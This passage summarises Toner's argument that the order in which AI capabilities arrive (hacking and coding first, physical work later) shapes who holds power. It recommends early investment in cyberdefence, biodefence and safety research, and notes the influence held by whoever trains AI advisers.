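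Toner argues that the order in which abilities arrive also matters, because it affects who has power and who can manage the situation. Coding and hacking improved early, long computer tasks followed, and physical work was still behind in 2026. That order first favoured people who already had chips, networks or stolen passwords, and did much less for anyone whose plan needed physical labour. Toner also expects new organisations to have an advantage if they can build their work around AI without old procedures in the way.

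The order in which AI capabilities arrive is partly a choice. Toner recommends putting effort into defensive uses now, including cyberdefence, biodefence and AI safety research, so that these become some of the things AI is best at. Because progress is uneven, attackers may get a useful tool years before defenders get the matching one, so defenders may not be able to wait for better models.

She also raises the possibility that people will stay in charge but rely increasingly on AI for advice. An AI adviser would not need a body or money, and the official it advised could remember last month's decisions for it, so most of the weaknesses of the 2025 models would matter little. Whoever trained the adviser and wrote its instructions would have much of the resulting influence.
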